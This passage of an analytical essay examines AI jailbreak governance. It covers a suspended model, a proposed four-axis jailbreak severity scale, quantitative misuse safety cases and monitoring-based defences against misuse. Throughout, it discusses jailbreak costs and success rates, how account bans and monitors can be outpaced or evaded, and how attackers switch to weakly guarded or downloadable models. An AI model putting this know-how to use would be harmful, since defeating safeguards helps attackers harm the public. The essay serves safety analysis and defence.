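The government's conclusion required more steps of inference. Amazon's technique would increase the risk from a foreign intelligence service only if it gave that service something it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Anthropic reported on 12 June that other public models found the same flaws without any bypass, so a spy agency interested in those flaws didn't need Fable 5. Any added danger would have to come from flaws that are harder to find, or from other, unreported jailbreaks. Both are possible, but the government hasn't publicly demonstrated either.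 By Anthropic's account, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic also warned that new releases would practically stop if governments recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak. This is a strong objection to such a rule, though a government could reply that it would apply the rule only to the most capable models. The government's treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to reconcile with the Fable order. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, then launched it in July, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the government restricted it, so Fable 5 had the stronger case for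 staying online if the models were judged by the breadth of their known jailbreaks.

Both companies accept some government involvement. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI accepted its limited preview as a short-term step but doesn't want such arrangements to become the long-term default.

### A scale from 0 to 4

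Anthropic argued that without an agreed way to rate jailbreaks, developers can't tell which findings are most urgent and governments can't tell when to act. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July that the company had a draft scale ready within days of Fable 5's return. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners working on the scale, which covers only hacking and gives each jailbreak four scores.

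| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
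| Ease of weaponization | How little work and prompting skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how much prompting expertise the attacker needs. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score if a jailbroken model produces mostly useless results and the attacker must be an expert to pick out the good ones.

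The sum of the four scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, which runs from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. For example, if each level were five times as serious as the one below, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

Adding scores makes sense on a scale of this kind. Let *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* be the four scores in the order of the table, and suppose that each extra point multiplies the seriousness by the same factor *k*. Then

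severity = *k*^(*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*) = *k*^*G* × *k*^*B* × *k*^*W* × *k*^*D*

so adding the scores amounts to multiplying the four effects. A jailbreak that gives attackers twice as much help on twice as many targets is four times as serious.

The draft rates a finding CJS-0 if it scores zero for capability gain, regardless of its scores on the other three axes. A technique that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have adds no danger, however broad, easy or public it is, but a plain sum would still give it points for those traits.

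Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, or because it becomes much worse when combined with another jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed.

Narrow jailbreaks are a good reason to allow such increases. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. One technique gets a model to find an unknown, critical flaw in a single widely used program. It works on nothing else, takes months to discover and needs many retries, so it scores 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A second technique, a public prompt that helps a little with many routine hacking tasks, scores 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12. The second total is more than twice the first, yet one attacker who got the first technique to work could break into every company that runs the program.

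### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that a lot of software includes. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Two of Anthropic's examples imagine that someone jailbroke a model in December 2021 and used it to discover the Log4Shell flaw, when no other tool or model could. The attacker would have gained a valuable secret, so Anthropic rates the jailbreak as more severe. In a third example, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but the ratings differ because the attacker has different alternatives.

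Log4Shell itself is as dangerous as ever to a server that still has it, and it keeps its maximum base score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws lessons about scoring jailbreaks from two decades of experience with CVSS and similar systems. But the CVSS base score rates what a flaw can do to a system, so a security team with an unrepaired server should use it. A developer deciding which jailbreak to fix should instead use Anthropic's scale, which rates what a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's existing tools.

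Amazon's finding resembles the third Log4Shell example if Anthropic's tests covered everything the technique can do. Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration, so the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be informational. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Mythos can find, the first score could be as high as 4.

Breadth wouldn't be zero in that case either, because Amazon's researchers found several vulnerabilities, and an attacker could repeat a request to read code and fix its flaws on any codebase. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks only one behaviour may therefore still work against many targets. Anthropic's statements in June stressed how few behaviours the technique unlocked, but the breadth axis also includes the number of targets.

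### What the scale implies for the choice of goal

Only one of the four scores measures universality, while two measure the attacker's effort. Discoverability roughly matches the search cost in the earlier formulas, and ease of weaponization covers the effort per query plus any other work needed to turn the technique into an attack. A developer could therefore lower two scores by making jailbreaks harder to find and use, and one by keeping them narrow.

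Raising attackers' costs can lower a jailbreak's scores for both discoverability and ease of weaponization, but the low discoverability score is less secure. It can jump from the lowest score to the highest overnight if somebody posts the technique online, while a low score for ease of weaponization stays low.

The rule about zero capability gain matters even more for the choice of goal, because a universal jailbreak of a model that can do nothing other tools can't would be CJS-0. A developer that accepted the scale would therefore have little reason to look for universal jailbreaks in its weaker models. It would first identify the abilities that no other tool offers and protect those against both narrow and universal jailbreaks. For Fable 5, this would mean protecting its ability to find flaws that other widely available models miss.

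The rating has no separate axis for account-level detection. The only connection is that a jailbreak needing many retries scores lower on ease of weaponization and also gives a monitor more attempts to notice. Suppose the same jailbreak works equally well on two equally capable models, and one developer closes accounts that misuse the model within an hour while the other never checks. The jailbreak gets the same score on both. That is reasonable for a rating of the technique, but a government deciding whether to suspend a model would also need to know how quickly the developer catches people who use the jailbreak.

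### Who does the grading?

Anthropic assessed Amazon's finding itself and called it minor. Its evidence was fairly good, but it had a strong interest in that conclusion because its newest model had just gone offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar problem in ordinary testing. They report that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee to act at all.

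A published scale makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a finding, because the developer has to defend four separate scores and can't rate the finding below their total. But this minimum offers little protection if the developer chooses the scores. Capability gain is the easiest score to abuse, since a zero there cancels the others. It also depends on which targets the assessor tries, and an assessor who tries only easy ones will find that weaker models do just as well.

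Outsiders can check a CVSS score fairly easily, because the formula is public and the inputs are facts about the flaw. To check the capability gain from a jailbreak, they need the technique, access to the model and several competing models for comparison. Government testers are the most likely to have all three. Anthropic has promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. In early July the Center for AI Safety, citing the Financial Times, reported that CAISI and the National Security Agency would have a central role in setting and monitoring standards for new models. A government that has just suspended a model isn't a neutral judge of that decision, but its incentives differ from the developer's.

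In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

The clearest difference is that the Frontier Model Forum backs it. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their support makes rival companies more likely to describe jailbreaks in the same terms, but it doesn't make the grading independent, since all six develop AI models. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's test, isn't a member.

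### A moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what else attackers can use, which changes whenever somebody releases a better model. Suppose that only one company's model can find a certain kind of serious flaw, and that a jailbreak unlocks this ability. That jailbreak would score high. If five companies had such models, each with such a jailbreak, each company could point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers would be better off with five models to choose from.

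A lot therefore depends on whether a rival's model counts as available when an attacker has to jailbreak it first. Anthropic's June comparison was fair in this respect because it reported that the other models needed no bypass. If jailbroken models counted too, the company with the weakest safeguards would set the baseline for everyone, and that baseline would be cheap to reach, at $58 for Grok 4.5 by FAR.AI's estimate.

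Measuring a jailbreak against the alternatives makes sense when a developer has to decide which jailbreak to fix first. Fixing one of five equivalent jailbreaks achieves little while the other four still work. But the scores can fall while attackers' total abilities rise, so they don't measure whether the industry as a whole is getting safer. It would help if all five companies agreed to fix the jailbreak, even though each company's own score gives it no reason to act alone.

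Anthropic gives another reason to relax once other models catch up. If many models can find a flaw, it says, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because the security community has long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That argument applies to people who disclose what they find, but attackers keep their discoveries secret. A flaw that several models can find remains dangerous until someone has looked for it, repaired it and persuaded users to install the repair. Log4Shell scores zero today because defenders have had years to repair it, but they may have had no time to repair a flaw that other models first became able to find last month.

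Scores can also become too low when a developer improves its own model. A technique that unlocks only routine work on one version may unlock expert work on the next. Amazon's technique would need a new assessment on any stronger model where it still worked, because the tests compared Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with what Fable 5 had found in June 2026.

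## Which goal stops which attacker?

Anthropic's severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time. To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer also needs to know how much risk remains when all the safeguards work together. The remaining risk depends on the attackers as much as on the safeguards, because 300 hours of extra work would make some attackers give up and barely delay others.

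### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help novices cause a large-scale disaster. A novice here means someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. The company has to show that the assistant adds less expected harm than a threshold the company set in advance.

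Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, in any order and with any prompts. The company scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each red-teamer, it plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent.

Banning the red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the company instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds to their total the hours an attacker would spend replacing it. A second red team works out that number by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. In the 200-answer example, an attacker who copies a public universal jailbreak goes through about four accounts. If each new account takes five hours, the three replacements raise the total from 7 hours to 22.

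Next, the company estimates how those hours affect the attacker's chances. Let *Q* be the number of dangerous requests a novice would make per hour if the model answered everything, and *E*(*r*) the extra hours it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Then

*p*(safeguarded) at *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) hours = *p*(unprotected) at *r*/*Q* hours

where *p* is the chance that an attempt has succeeded by that time. In this model, safeguards only postpone success, and the risk falls because some attackers give up first. The expected harm per year is

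*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from each success, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of hours that attackers will spend. The company subtracts the risk that would exist without its assistant and compares the difference with the threshold.

Suppose ten people a year attempt the 200-answer project and none could succeed without the model. Anyone who gets all 200 answers has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster. The attackers give up at a steady rate, after 100 hours on average. The company will accept one disaster in ten years, or 0.1 a year. The last column shows the risk if the attackers give up after 200 hours on average.

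| What attackers can use | Hours for 200 answers | Share who last that long | Disasters per year | Disasters per year if attackers last 200 hours on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public universal jailbreak | 7 | 93% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| A universal jailbreak they must find | 47 | 63% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Only narrow jailbreaks | 300 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The company meets its threshold only if attackers have nothing but narrow jailbreaks and give up after 100 hours on average. If they last 200 hours on average, the risk is more than twice the threshold. Even if a red team measured the 300 hours perfectly, the company wouldn't know whether its model was safe enough.

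### Measured and guessed inputs

Attackers' patience is one of several inputs that no red team can measure.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Hours to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests |
| Hours to replace a banned account | A second red team, plus expert judgement about illegal methods |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Expert estimates informed by tests of what the model can do |
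| Dangerous requests per hour | Expert estimates informed by the same tests |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert estimates |
| Attempts per year, hours attackers will invest, damage per success | Expert estimates |

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and acknowledge that some of its six assumptions are false. For example, they assume that no novice can cause a disaster in under two weeks, and that attackers ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards. A company can compensate by choosing cautious parameter values, but overly cautious values will cause repeated false alarms.

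The model is more useful for comparing responses to a crisis. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. They define this as a jailbreak that automatically rewrites any question so that the AI model answers as it would with no restrictions. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. A company that repaired its safeguards or restricted access within a month would have acted in time. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead anyone new to attempt an attack, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is circulating on a public forum.

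A month before Clymer and colleagues published their example safety case, Google DeepMind said in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that it intended to build safety cases for misuse. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, UK AISI presents the example as one possible route and expects developers to adapt it, for instance with stricter thresholds or different threat models.

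Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that putting numbers on such arguments is difficult because high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it, and simple ways of combining the claims often assume that they are independent. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 60% chance of all being true. Real claims are seldom independent, since the same specialists may supply the evidence for several of them.

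Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI instead divide an attack into steps. Experts estimate ranges for the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A simulation then combines these ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine types of cyberattack and uses AI models as simulated experts alongside human ones. The results still depend on guesses, but the ranges at least show how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues concede that their method partly shares the problem of confidence.

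Data from real attacks could eventually replace some of the guesses, but there is little data yet on harm caused with AI. The lack of recent biological weapons attacks does limit how high that risk can have been so far. Even the measured inputs become outdated quickly. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the pace of AI development makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

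### The same project for two attackers

A single average hides large differences between attackers. Suppose two attackers both need the 200 answers. One is a person working alone, with 100 hours and one account that they can't replace. The other is a group with 300 accounts and 5,000 hours, roughly what three people work in a year. In the first three rows of the table, the developer doesn't close accounts, while in the last row it closes each one after about 60 queries.

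| Situation | Needed for 200 answers | Lone person | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has published a universal jailbreak | 7 hours | Succeeds | Succeeds with 0.1% of its hours |
| A universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find | 47 hours | Succeeds with half the time left | Succeeds with 1% of its hours |
| Only narrow jailbreaks exist | 300 hours | Runs out of time after 66 answers | Succeeds with 6% of its hours |
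| The developer closes accounts | About 4 accounts | Loses access after about 60 answers | Succeeds with about 4 of its 300 accounts |

Eliminating universal jailbreaks stops the lone person, and so does closing the account. The developer could also make each answer take half an hour to get, so that the person would use up all 100 hours even with a public universal jailbreak. Making universal jailbreaks harder to find would stop this person only if finding one took more than 93 hours and nobody published one.

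Account closure also makes the scenario in the table's second row less likely, because a person searching for a jailbreak would soon lose their only account. They would have to copy a technique from someone else, or develop one on a downloadable model and hope it also worked on the target model.

The lone person's failure in the third row depends on needing 200 answers. Anthropic expects an amateur to need dozens, which is closer to 50. Finding narrow jailbreaks for 50 answers would take 75 hours, and the lone person would finish well before running out of time. Unless each narrow jailbreak takes longer to find, the developer would then have to rely on closing the account, which would be likely after 75 hours of failed attempts.

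None of these measures stops the group. If ten members share the work, even the 300 hours that narrow jailbreaks require come to only 30 hours each. To stop the group, the developer would have to make each answer take 25 hours to get, or close accounts so quickly that most never produced a useful answer. Linking the group's accounts to one another would work much better, as would withholding the dangerous ability from everyone the developer hasn't vetted.

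### One disaster or many crimes

Slowing the group down may still be worthwhile, depending on what it wants to do. In 5,000 hours, the group can complete about 740 projects of 200 answers each with one universal jailbreak, but 16 if it has only narrow jailbreaks. If the developer closes each account after 60 queries but can't link the accounts to each other, the group's 300 accounts run out after about 90 projects.

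If the project is a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether the group has time for 740 projects or 16, since the first success could kill thousands of people. If each project is a break-in at a different company, limiting the group to narrow jailbreaks prevents about 98% of the crimes. It also changes which companies are worth attacking. At an illustrative $50 an hour, the labour for a break-in costs about $15,000 with narrow jailbreaks and $350 with a universal one. The higher cost would deter a criminal who expects to earn $5,000 from a small business, but not one who expects to earn $1 million from a large company.

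Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris made a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024). They assumed that AI-assisted bioterrorism would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries. For hacking, they thought that keeping criminal queries below 100,000 might be enough to limit damage to $100 million, or about $1,000 per query. They reasoned that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than those people adds to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper.

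From this they concluded that a developer could prevent catastrophic misuse even if skilled people could still jailbreak its models. For biology, they would have the developer remove dangerous material from the main model's training data and offer a separate service to users who show identification such as a passport. The service might cost five times as much, partly to pay for monitoring. Several different AI monitors would check the exchanges, and human specialists would read the most suspicious ones. The developer would permanently ban anyone it caught and refer them to the FBI.

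This monitoring can work even if it misses most harmful queries. If it has a 5% chance of catching each one, an attacker who needs 100 queries has a 99.4% chance of being caught before finishing. The estimate assumes that one caught query ends the project, a stricter rule than the three flags in the earlier example. It also assumes that reviewers act quickly, so Redwood Research suggests pausing accounts with many queries awaiting review.

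Banning a bioterrorist after they have received all the answers they need doesn't remove what they have learned. The police might still find them before they finish the laboratory work, but the developer would no longer control the outcome. A late ban on a cybercriminal, however, can still protect later victims. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore accept cheaper monitoring for hacking, with people reading perhaps the most suspicious 0.01% of inputs. The developer would estimate the total damage from criminal use and add measures such as identity checks if the damage grew too large.

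A 99.4% chance of catching each attacker isn't enough if there are many of them. With 200 independent attackers, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finishes without being caught. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore propose that the company must shut the biology service down or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models.

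The argument is weakest if an attacker needs only a few answers. At the same 5% rate, someone who needs 30 queries is caught 79% of the time, and someone who needs 10 only 40%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubted that so few queries would help a bioterrorist much, but recognised that their argument might depend on this.

### When one software flaw is enough

A reader of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* objected on the Alignment Forum that models would eventually outperform human experts. The reader argued that a handful of answers could then be dangerous, and that states, which can already hire human experts, would also have a reason to attack the models. The respondent accepted this but suggested that it might happen only after AI had transformed the world, perhaps enough to make all human labour obsolete.

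In hacking, it has happened much sooner, as Mythos 5 showed. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network UK AISI had built. A criminal with such a model gets cheap labour and can also get work done that few people could do at any price.

A single result can be valuable to an attacker. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, each with its official fix, and asked them to write exploits. With the developers' external safeguards switched off, the most capable models managed to run code of their choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average. An attacker who can turn a published fix into an exploit can use it against everyone who hasn't yet installed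 the update. At $1,000 of damage per query, a limit of 100,000 queries would be far too high for requests like these.

The companies' rules only partly reflect this change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of previously unknown flaws as a major sign of danger. But it was still an open question how to weigh a little help to many novices against a lot of help to one attacker planning a large attack. A developer worried about the novices can concentrate on reducing the volume of misuse, while one worried about the single attacker also has to defend against narrow jailbreaks, much as it would in biology.

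The number of queries is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort when the attacker uses an AI agent. In a CAISI test of safeguards, a model working on an exploit could take up to 300 turns on one task. A person might type a single request, but a monitor that checked every turn would have up to 300 chances to catch the agent. If it had a 5% chance on each turn, it would have a 95% chance of catching the agent within 60 turns. But the agent may finish within hours, too fast for human reviewers, so automatic systems would have to stop the work as it happened. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an unsolved problem for their safety case.

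Some of the original argument survives, because one flaw doesn't always lead to a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open AI models, looked back on a rush of critical flaw disclosures in October 2026, including PHP2Shell, a flaw in the web programming language PHP. Lambert saw the rush as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, but also took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. Defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it, and they have more time to do so when fewer attackers have working exploits. Ordinary fraud and extortion also still depend on volume.

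### Attackers who go elsewhere

In practice, both attackers can switch from the well-defended model considered so far to another one. A commercial model with weaker safeguards is the easiest alternative. FAR.AI estimates that the lone person could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, compared with more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5.

Downloadable models can be even easier to misuse. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published by FAR.AI on 11 May 2026, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model blocked every plainly worded harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. With any of three jailbreaks, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain.

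One of the three jailbreaks had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged on the new one and took an attacker about 15 minutes to use. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. With the public jailbreak, the lone person in the example could get all 200 answers in about 7 hours.

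Struppek and colleagues attacked the version that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, where the company could add classifiers or close accounts. All three goals depend on the developer having that kind of control, so none of them applies to copies that people have downloaded.

Better refusal training doesn't solve this, because users can remove it from a downloaded model. The training may also leave gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable downloadable model when it was released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with public jailbreaks, but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

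Running one of these models at full strength takes more than a home computer. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-centre chips. The lone person would probably have to rent such machines or use a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could monitor its customers, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by distributors and governments, as well as developers, might contribute to an attack.

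Honest customers may switch as well. Another reader of the post by Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagined being a biology student whose vaccine work looked suspicious. After a temporary ban, the student would move to a competitor with looser safeguards, and might pay more to do so. If many scientists did the same, the developer with the strictest safeguards would lose business without making weapons any harder to build.

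### Does the weakest model set the limit?

FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that overall security "greatly depends on the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models". This is hard to dispute for any task that a poorly defended model can do. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 wouldn't hinder an attacker who can get the same answers from Grok. Raising Grok's safeguards to Fable's level would do much more to hinder that attacker.

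But the strongest models can do things that weaker ones can't. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, didn't refuse the hacking tasks that UK AISI and CAISI gave it, but it didn't manage to run its own code in any of the 41 browser cases, while the best models did so in 20. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. An attacker who wanted browser exploits would have gained nothing by switching to Kimi K3, so the safeguards on the stronger models were still an obstacle.

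That advantage doesn't last long. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best downloadable models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, suggests that the gap has not shrunk further. If that gap holds, a downloadable model would match the hacking ability of Fable 5, released in June 2026, around the turn of the year. UK AISI warns, however, that its results can't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

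The older abilities also become cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but a criminal who attacks many poorly defended targets might accept that because it is so much cheaper.

Which goal stops which attacker depends on the task and the date. Researchers could study this with human uplift trials, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes as comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. To show how much protection a closed model's safeguards add, the group without access should have the best downloadable model, not just a search engine.

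The evidence is much weaker for biology. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were right. UK AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other subjects. The earlier experiment in which GPT-5 did not improve Qwen3-235B's biology score tested only question answering, and an amateur trying to make a real weapon would also need help when laboratory work went wrong.

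Even if the lag were the same in both fields, it would help defenders more against hacking than against biological weapons. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Six months is long enough to fix a lot of software, though not to get everyone to install the fixes. Biological weapons exploit weaknesses in the human body, which can't be patched like software, so the same six months would protect far fewer people unless governments used them to improve disease detection, vaccines and treatments.
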